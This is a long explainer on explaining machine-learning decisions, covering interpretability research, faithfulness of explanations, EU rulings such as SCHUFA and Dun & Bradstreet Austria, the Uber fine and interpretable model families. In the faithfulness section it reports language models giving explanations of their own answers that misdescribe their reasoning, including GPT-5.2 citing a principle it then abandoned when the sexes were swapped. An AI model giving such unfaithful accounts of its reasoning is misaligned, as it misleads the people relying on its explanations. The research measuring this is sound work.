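# Explaining machine learning decisions and predicting their consequences in deployed systems

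## What explaining a decision and foreseeing its effects mean

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to produce scores that heavily influence human decisions. Banks use it to grant loans, hospitals to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, schools to find pupils at risk of dropping out, and courts to judge whether a defendant is likely to miss a trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of the US population lived in places where judges consulted such scores before trial.

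Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from past records instead of a programmer writing it. The organisation that uses a system (the deployer) is often not the one that built it (the provider), and staff at both may be unable to say why it gave a particular result. People therefore ask for an explanation, meaning an account of why the system made its decision. They also ask for foresight, meaning some idea, before the system goes into use, of how its decisions will affect the people who receive them. Unlike an explanation, foresight requires knowledge of the people and institutions around the system as well as the system itself.

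### From inputs to a decision

An invented example makes the steps concrete. A lender has trained a model on the records of past borrowers. The model takes three facts about an applicant: yearly income in thousands of euros, debt ratio (the share of income that goes on existing debts) and number of late payments. It combines them into a score:

score = −1 + 0.05 × income − 4 × debt ratio − 0.8 × late payments

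The lender approves the loan if the score is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise. One applicant earns 40,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 0.4 and has paid late once. The table compares this person with the average applicant.

| | Refused applicant | Average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 40 | 50 |
| Debt ratio | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.25 |
| Calculation | −1 + 2 − 1.6 − 0.8 | −1 + 2.5 − 1.2 − 0.2 |
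| Score | −1.4 | 0.1 |
| Predicted chance of repaying | about 20% | about 52% |

The percentages come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method in which the score is the logarithm of the odds, here the odds of repayment. A score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), so a score of 0 means a 50% chance of repayment. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its models by logistic regression, on inputs that included debt ratio and the number of late payments.

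The model produces only the score. The cut-off of 0 is the threshold, and "refuse if the score is below 0" is the decision rule, which the lender chose and could change without changing the model. A cut-off at a probability of 0.5 is common, as the teaching chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* notes, but it makes sense for this lender only if a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. If a default costs 4,000 euros and a repaid loan earns 1,000, the lender breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%, a score of about 1.4, and should refuse the average applicant too. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer worked out the best threshold for known probabilities and patient utilities in 1975. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds that practitioners have generally not based their thresholds on that result.

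After a threshold is applied, an organisation usually decides what happens to the applicant. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence that runs from information about a person to a risk score, a label such as "high risk", a decision, and an outcome. Staff may follow the label, weigh it against other things they know, or disregard it. In one large trial that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so it could change very little, however good its recommendations were.

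### Why large models are hard to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for a function that its owner keeps secret. Disclosing a function ends the secrecy but does much less to make a complicated function understandable. Someone with a neural network's files can print every number in it and record every intermediate value as it runs, but may still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

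Three of the loan model's four numbers apply to named quantities. For example, an extra thousand euros of income adds 0.05 to the score, whoever the applicant is. A large language model has billions or even trillions of numbers, and hardly any have such a clear meaning. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron combines many values from earlier in the network and passes on a result that is not simply proportional to them, so the effect of any single number depends on the input.

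For years researchers also believed that individual neurons mixed unrelated concepts. In one well-known case, a single neuron in a vision network became active for pictures of cats' faces and also for pictures of car bonnets. According to the leading theory, superposition, a network with too few neurons has to use the same ones for unrelated concepts. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence. In preliminary audits of one open language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) had one main function, and only 2–4% remained unexplained, though these figures depend on what counts as a single function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them.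 A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Understanding each part of a model does not, however, make the whole understandable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep, for each word or word fragment, to leave their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone tracing the calculation behind a single word therefore has far more neurons to follow in the larger model, even if each one is clear. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed to explain fully how networks work. *Interpretability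 team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a substantial shift towards research that can help with safety sooner, much of it on catching and diagnosing particular misbehaviour.

### Local and global, built in and after the fact

A global explanation, such as the lender's formula, accounts for every output the model can give. A local explanation accounts for a single output, and perhaps for what the model does with very similar inputs. The refused applicant might learn from a local explanation that a high debt ratio and a late payment brought the score below the threshold. That may be all the applicant wants, but an inspector checking the lender's policy needs something closer to the formula.

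*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives the small decision tree, a flow chart of questions ending in a prediction, as an example of a model that people can understand as a whole. But as Lipton observes, a tree can grow very large while the path through it for any one case stays short, so a person could check every step behind a particular refusal without understanding the overall policy. Local explanations can also be fragile. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, may look very different after a single pixel changes.

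Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation, which serves as the explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from another method applied afterwards. For example, researchers might fit a small model that imitates the large one on cases similar to a particular applicant's, or train a text generator to write reasons. According to Lipton, post hoc methods are attractive because they let people interpret an opaque model without giving up any of its predictive performance.

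Rudin holds that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" somewhere. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and the person reading it does not know whether theirs is one of them. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Models that predict whether someone will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in American data. An explanation based on race could therefore reproduce most of the predictions while giving a false reason for each one.

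### Faithfulness and simulatability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper describes an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge believes that such an explanation reflects how a risk score was produced.

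An explanation can help users without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the system reached its answer. For example, a system could highlight random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Better performance by users is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful, and neither is a reader's opinion that it looks right.

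Jacovi and Goldberg disagree with Rudin on two points. They think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be checked. Researchers had described attention, a component of language models that weights some words more than others, as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this. They also expect that nobody will find a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model, so they ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This seems the more useful standard for systems already in use, but it doesn't resolve Rudin's difficulty for individuals, because a method that is faithful overall can still explain an individual applicant's decision unfaithfully.

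Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe a large model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

One widely used proxy is simulatability. Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every step to the prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still defines it this way and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. The loan formula is simulatable because a person can work it out with pencil and paper. A formula of the same form with ten thousand inputs would not be, so Lipton denies that linear models or trees are inherently interpretable.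 In research on post hoc explanations, the word has come to mean how well someone given an explanation can predict what the system will do with new inputs, which an experimenter can score.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to the explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers. A second model saw a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered question, and predicted the answer to the altered one, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

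gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure, so their explanations helped the predictors but left most of the errors in place. Some explanations made predictions worse. When GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women, it chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. The predictors were language models, so the figures do not show how well people would have done.

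A high score on such a test is evidence that an explanation is faithful, but not proof. The imitation built on race would help an observer predict many outputs correctly, but for the wrong reason.

### Predicting outputs and predicting consequences

Simulatability measures only how well people can predict the system's own output. Anyone with the loan formula can work out that a person with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 0.5 and no late payments will score exactly 0 and get the loan. No explanation could be better for this purpose, and checking the prediction requires no knowledge of borrowers.

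The 20% is an estimate of whether the applicant would repay, and the formula has no term for what a refusal would do to them. The applicant may go without a car and lose a job that depends on it, borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, or escape a debt that would have ended in default. These are downstream effects, meaning what happens to people and institutions because someone acts on a system's decisions. Knowing the effect of a refusal would require comparing the applicant's life after a refusal with the same life after an approval, but only one of the two happens.

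Raji and colleagues argue that a score affects outcomes only by influencing decisions, so telling a nurse or a judge that a risk is 80% improves nothing by itself. They conclude that nobody can evaluate the consequences of a deployment in advance by examining only the formal properties of a model. A prediction can be enough to guide a decision when the effects of acting are well known. In their example, everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry, so a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry one. The effects of loans, detention and extra tuition are uncertain and differ from person to person, so a prediction alone is not enough to make those decisions.

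Evidence from deployed systems supports this, though not always clearly. The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool widely used in hospitals, had a reported accuracy score above 0.80 (area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients in hospital. Much of that is a failure to predict, but staff also learn to stop responding when false alarms are frequent, and that harm depends on the ward as much as on the model. In education, Liu and colleagues contrast two programmes. A six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, whereas an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested weak effects or none. The two differed in pupils, setting and study design, so the contrast cannot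 show which factor mattered, but it does show that flagging students at risk does not guarantee helping them.

An explanation can still help readers foresee harm if they have knowledge from outside the model. Lipton recounts a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. Had a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. This is one way that acting on a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Someone who understood the model could have foreseen the harm if they also knew how hospitals treat asthma, but without that knowledge they might have sent the patients home.

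## Why people are owed explanations, and what the law requires

An explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. A hospital inspecting its pneumonia model wants to find faults before they harm patients. Someone refused a loan may want to reverse the decision, do better next time, or simply know the bank's reasons for treating people as it does.

### What an explanation is for

To contest a decision, a person must show that it was wrong. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." Suppose the late payment on the loan applicant's file belongs to somebody else. Deleting it raises the score from −1.4 to −0.6, which is still too low for approval. If the applicant's true debt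 ratio is also 0.25, not the recorded 0.4, the score rises to 0, and the lender's own rule requires approval. To make that case, the applicant must know which facts the lender used and roughly how much each one counted.

An applicant who accepts a refusal and hopes for a loan next year needs to know what to change. A full explanation of the score may not help with that. If the model relies mainly on age, the applicant can learn exactly why the score was low and still be able to do nothing but wait. Good advice can also hide a mistake. If the lender has wrongly counted somebody else's late payment against an applicant, the applicant may pay off debt to make up for it and never discover the error.

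Regulators and courts have to find errors across many decisions, and even a complete copy of the rule may not be enough to do that. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they should hold. For example, a lender might publish a simple formula that deducts points from applicants who fill in the form in capital letters. Everyone could see how the rule works, but not whether capital letters are related to repayment or merely stand in for schooling or nationality. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document why they built a model as they did, including what they chose to predict and from which data.

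*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that institutions also owe people explanations when their decisions are correct. Banks, employers and welfare offices make rules for people who had no say in them and often cannot go elsewhere. Vredenburgh argues that people in this position need to be able to look after their own interests, an ability she calls informed self-advocacy. They can plan if they know the rules in advance, and they can hold somebody responsible if they learn afterwards how the rules led to a decision.

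### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers think that evidence of reliability matters more than explanation and can often replace it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) compares medical AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone understood its mechanism, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. Evidence that these drugs help justifies their use. London adds that medical theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be incomplete or wrong, so preferring explainable systems could lead doctors to choose a plausible explanation over better results. He would instead ask for proof that a system is accurate for a stated purpose.

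Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and its consequences, not the technology behind it. Nobody needs an explanation when a program puts a holiday photograph in the wrong album. Robbins sees a dilemma for serious decisions, where people want an explanation so that they can check whether the system relied on acceptable considerations. If they already know which considerations are acceptable, they could write the rule themselves and would not need machine learning. If they do not know, the explanation cannot help them judge.

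This seems overstated. A lender can know that late payments are a legitimate consideration and religion is not, without knowing how many points to deduct for a late payment. Machine learning can supply the weights, and an explanation can still reveal that the model uses a consideration nobody would accept. Recognising a bad reason is also easier than listing all the bad reasons in advance. When a model counted asthma in a patient's favour, doctors could see the danger without having foreseen it.

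London's argument is harder to answer, and for some tools it looks right. A patient and a radiologist want the same thing from a program that finds tumours, and a trial can show whether they get it. But lenders and applicants have partly opposed interests, so a system can work reliably for the lender while treating applicants badly. Jobseekers also can hardly avoid every employer that uses screening software, whereas patients can usually refuse a medicine. Finally, reliability is measured over many decisions. If a system is right 95 times in 100, the other five people need a way to show that the decisions about them were wrong, which an accuracy figure can't provide.

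The comparison with medicines also depends on having evidence as good as a drug trial's. Epic's sepsis tool had a respectable accuracy score before an outside evaluation found that it missed two thirds of cases. The pneumonia model is a harder example for London, because it was right about the patients in its records and would have passed a test of accuracy on them. A trial in which doctors acted on its predictions might have exposed the problem, but only by putting asthmatic patients at risk. Someone reading the model could have found the problem before any trial.

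### The GDPR's two articles

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, contains the best-known legal rules on the subject. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their point of view, and contest the decision.

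Article 15 lets people see the data that an organisation holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), people subject to the decisions described in Article 22 can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for them. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without waiting for a request. The right to information in Article 15 supports the right to challenge a decision in Article 22, since a person who doesn't know how a decision was made has little basis for challenging it.

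In the GDPR, the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding on its own. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the regulation entitled anyone to an explanation of a particular decision or only to a general description of the system.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

Article 22 covers decisions, but many organisations buy a score from another company and then decide for themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that tells banks and other clients how creditworthy people are. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

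In the case decided in CJEU (2023), a lender had refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and requested the erasure of entries that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the CJEU.

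Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically. On the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that if a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

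The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under Article 15(1)(h) to explain its score. The bank might have that duty, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ could be left without an explanation.

The consequences for SCHUFA went beyond having to explain its scores. Article 22 prohibits scoring of this kind unless an exception covers it, even if nobody invokes the article. The German law that might have provided an exception regulates how companies use scores, not how they produce them, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the law was compatible with the GDPR. The CJEU left the question of compatibility to that court.

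The ruling's reach depends on how much clients rely on a score. It would probably not cover the recommendations that employment caseworkers largely ignored in the trial that Liu and colleagues describe. Many lenders must fall between those caseworkers and the German banks, combining a score with other information about the applicant, and the CJEU set no numerical test for when reliance becomes strong. A scoring company may find this hard to judge because it depends on how its clients use the score.

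### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as an explanation

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what an organisation must tell people about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her, by automated assessment, as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency in October 2019.

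CK had won, but she received nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert's list contained the following:

- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
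- the value that the agency gave CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. There was good reason to check, because the information CK had received showed her credit standing to be very good, while the agency's actual profile had led the operator to turn her down.

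The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism worked and of its result. That ended the argument over whether the right exists. The Court reasoned that people need this information to express their view of a decision and contest it. Even if its system is complex, the organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement.

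The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. In the invented loan case, the lender might write that it would have approved the loan if the debt ratio had been 0.05 and everything else the same. The applicant could easily understand this statement, known as a counterfactual explanation, and might act on it. But it would not reveal that the lender had counted a late payment, let alone one that belonged to somebody else. The Court wanted explanations to help people contest decisions, and a counterfactual explanation may not do that. The Court's suggestion does not bind the Vienna court, which could ask for more.

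The Court requires an account of the principles "actually applied" to be faithful, short and clear, and these requirements can conflict. A lender using a simple formula with three inputs can meet them all. With a large neural network, a short explanation will usually come from a post hoc method that may misdescribe the decision, and the Court does not specify how accurate the explanation must be. It does address the flagrant discrepancy in CK's case, requiring the agency to explain any difference between its actual profile of her and the result it reported to her.

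A company may not refuse to explain a decision just by invoking trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court must decide case by case, so the CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. CK therefore has no automatic right to see the scores of other people that the expert thought necessary for checking the agency's account, but a court could examine them in her place.

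The Vienna court had not asked about the "envisaged consequences" in Article 15, so the Court noted only that guidelines from European data protection authorities call for "real, tangible examples". In one of their examples, a car insurer monitors driving and tells customers that dangerous driving may raise their premiums. The customer learns what the insurer may decide, but not what that decision may lead to, such as losing a job that depends on having a car. On this reading, Article 15 requires much less foresight than its wording might suggest.

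### The fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to decisions about work in August 2026, when it fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for how the company had deactivated drivers' accounts. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

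The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a collective complaint with the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026), the fine was for incidents between 2018 and 2022, in which Uber made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits and did not tell drivers as much about them as Article 13 requires.

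Neither ground depends on whether the drivers had done anything wrong. According to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026), some of the French drivers were suspected of taking unnecessary detours to increase their fares. But a driver might also take a detour to avoid a closed road, and can explain this only if somebody is there to listen. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

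Gore-Langton ranks the fine as the second largest under the GDPR, after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring data to the United States. Uber called its fine disproportionate and said that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported no final judicial decision.

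### Decisions in which a person takes part

Article 22 protects people much less when an employee really makes the decision and the software's output is only one influence on it. Two newer EU laws apply more broadly.

Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit applies from 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. Article 18(8) covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. For a refused loan applicant, this is probably the most useful right, because it does not depend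 on showing how heavily the lender relied on the score. The duty falls on the lender, so a bank that buys its scores will need to learn from the supplier how they work.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing.

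Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that it does not apply whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. It would then mainly cover decisions that a person made with substantial help from software, such as a recruiter's choice among candidates whom a program had ranked. BEUC argues that the explanation should be detailed enough to show whether the deployer broke the Act, for instance by failing to have a human oversee the system, so that people can complain to the authorities. It has asked for official guidelines that say this and require any deployer who refuses to explain a decision to give written reasons for refusing. It fears that the right could become a formality without them.

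It is not settled whether anyone can use Article 86, the AI Act's right to an explanation, yet. The Act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same months for the Act as a whole and for these sections. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment gives it no new date, so on a literal reading the right has existed since August 2026.

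Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system is high-risk until December 2027. A person seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list identifies those systems without the postponed rules.

Under Article 111(2), which was also amended, the Act applies to operators (a term that includes deployers) of high-risk systems in service before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. Every system in use at the end of 2026 went into service before December 2027, so if Article 111(2) also covers Article 86, the right has almost nothing to apply to at present, and many older private systems could stay outside it for years. Deployers of systems intended for public authorities have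 until August 2030 to comply. People refused a job or a benefit would therefore be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027, and the GDPR is a better place for them to start.

### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders had to give reasons long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can request them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

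Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and reporting the factors with the largest shortfalls. In the loan example, the applicant falls short by 0.6 points on late payments, 0.5 on income and 0.4 on debt ratio, so a notice would list them in that order. The notice would not have to include the points or the formula, and the applicant would gain no right to have a human review the case.

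The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender using complex algorithms cannot refuse to give reasons on the grounds that its model is too opaque, and cannot just tick the nearest item on a sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from guidance.

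Some states have adopted rules that cover more than credit decisions. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would require deployers of high-risk systems to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision in areas such as employment, housing and lending, and a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. Legislators later moved its start from February to June 2026 while businesses pressed for a rewrite, so the 2024 text may not reflect what deployers there must do now. California's privacy regulations give businesses until 1 January 2027 to start notifying people before using technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions. On request, businesses will also have to explain the technology's logic and how it affected the outcome.

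South Korea has had a right closer to the GDPR's since March 2024. Under its Personal Information Protection Act, people can ask for an explanation of a decision that a fully automated system made about them, and can refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires operators of "high-impact" systems to have a plan for explaining results and the main criteria behind them. But operators have to explain these only as far as is technically feasible, which gives those with opaque models an excuse that the CJEU has refused to accept.

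## Models simple enough for people to read

A lender that cannot explain an opaque model could replace it with one that people can read. Point-scoring systems, sparse decision trees and generalised additive models are three families of interpretable model that suit tabular data, which has a row for each person and a column for each named fact.

### Point-scoring systems

A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts, and the user adds them up. The loan formula converts easily to this form if one point stands for 0.4 of the original score.

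| Fact about the applicant | Points | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Each full 8,000 euros of yearly income | +1 | +5 |
| Each full 0.1 of debt ratio | −1 | −4 |
| Each late payment | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 3 or more to approve | −1 |

A total of −1 corresponds to 0.4 × (−1) − 1 = −1.4, the applicant's original score, so the predicted chance of repaying is still about 20%. A lender that needs an 80% chance would require 6 points.

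Rounding changes some decisions, however. Someone with an income of 60,000 euros, a debt ratio of 0.5 and no late payments just qualifies under the formula, but gets only 7 − 5 = 2 points from the table. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of a logistic regression tends to give inaccurate models, and recommends choosing the whole numbers directly. An algorithm looks for points between −10 and 10 that minimise

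average prediction error + λ × number of facts used

where λ is the amount of accuracy the developer would give up to have one line fewer in the table. With ten candidate facts there are already about 17 trillion possible tables. An algorithm called RiskSLIM finds the best or nearly the best one within minutes for a moderate number of facts. One of its tables predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. Four of its five lines add a point each, for prior arrests or for being 18 to 24 at release, and the fifth deducts a point for being 40 or older. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

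### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree is sparse if it has few leaves, the end points where it gives a prediction. Older methods such as CART, from 1984, build a tree greedily. They pick the question that best separates the records at that moment, do the same within each branch, and then prune. Because they never optimise the tree as a whole, they may use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. Newer methods minimise a cost for the whole tree:

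share of training records misclassified + λ × number of leaves

If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects at least 1% of the records. A tree with 4 leaves that misclassifies 20% of records has a penalized error of 0.24, so it beats a tree with 9 leaves that misclassifies 17% and has a penalized error of 0.26.

An algorithm called CORELS applies the same idea to lists of if-then rules. From Florida records, it produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list's error rates on these records were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that requires more than 130 inputs and is widely used in American courts.

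### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j)

In the loan example, y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of repayment. The function g converts that probability into log odds, β0 is a baseline, and f_j(x_j) is the contribution of input j. The original loan formula is the special case in which every f_j is a straight line. With a curve, extra income could matter a lot up to 40,000 euros and hardly at all above 100,000.

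Developers can fit the curves as splines, which are smooth pieces joined end to end, or build them from small decision trees, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues did in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). With trees, every curve starts flat. The algorithm fits a very small tree, using a single input, to the remaining errors and adds the result to that input's curve. It then moves on to another input and continues for many rounds. The researchers repeated the training on 100 random resamples of their data and averaged the curves. A curve was uncertain where its 100 versions disagreed.

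Some effects depend on two inputs together, so the researchers also added the most useful pairs of inputs, and a reader can view each pair as a heat map. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this type.

The developers make the curves readable by shifting each one so that it averages 0 over the training records. A positive value then raises the prediction above the baseline and a negative value lowers it. In their model of deaths from pneumonia, the curve for age is at −0.27 for patients under 50 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The difference is 0.62 in log odds, so an 86-year-old's predicted odds of dying are nearly twice those of a 40-year-old with the same other findings, ignoring the model's terms for pairs of features.

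### What the pneumonia model revealed

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system based on readable rules had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. This link was misleading because it arose from asthmatic patients usually having gone straight to intensive care.

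The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct this, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. A network might, for example, have assigned a low risk to pregnant women because they too had received extra care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression.

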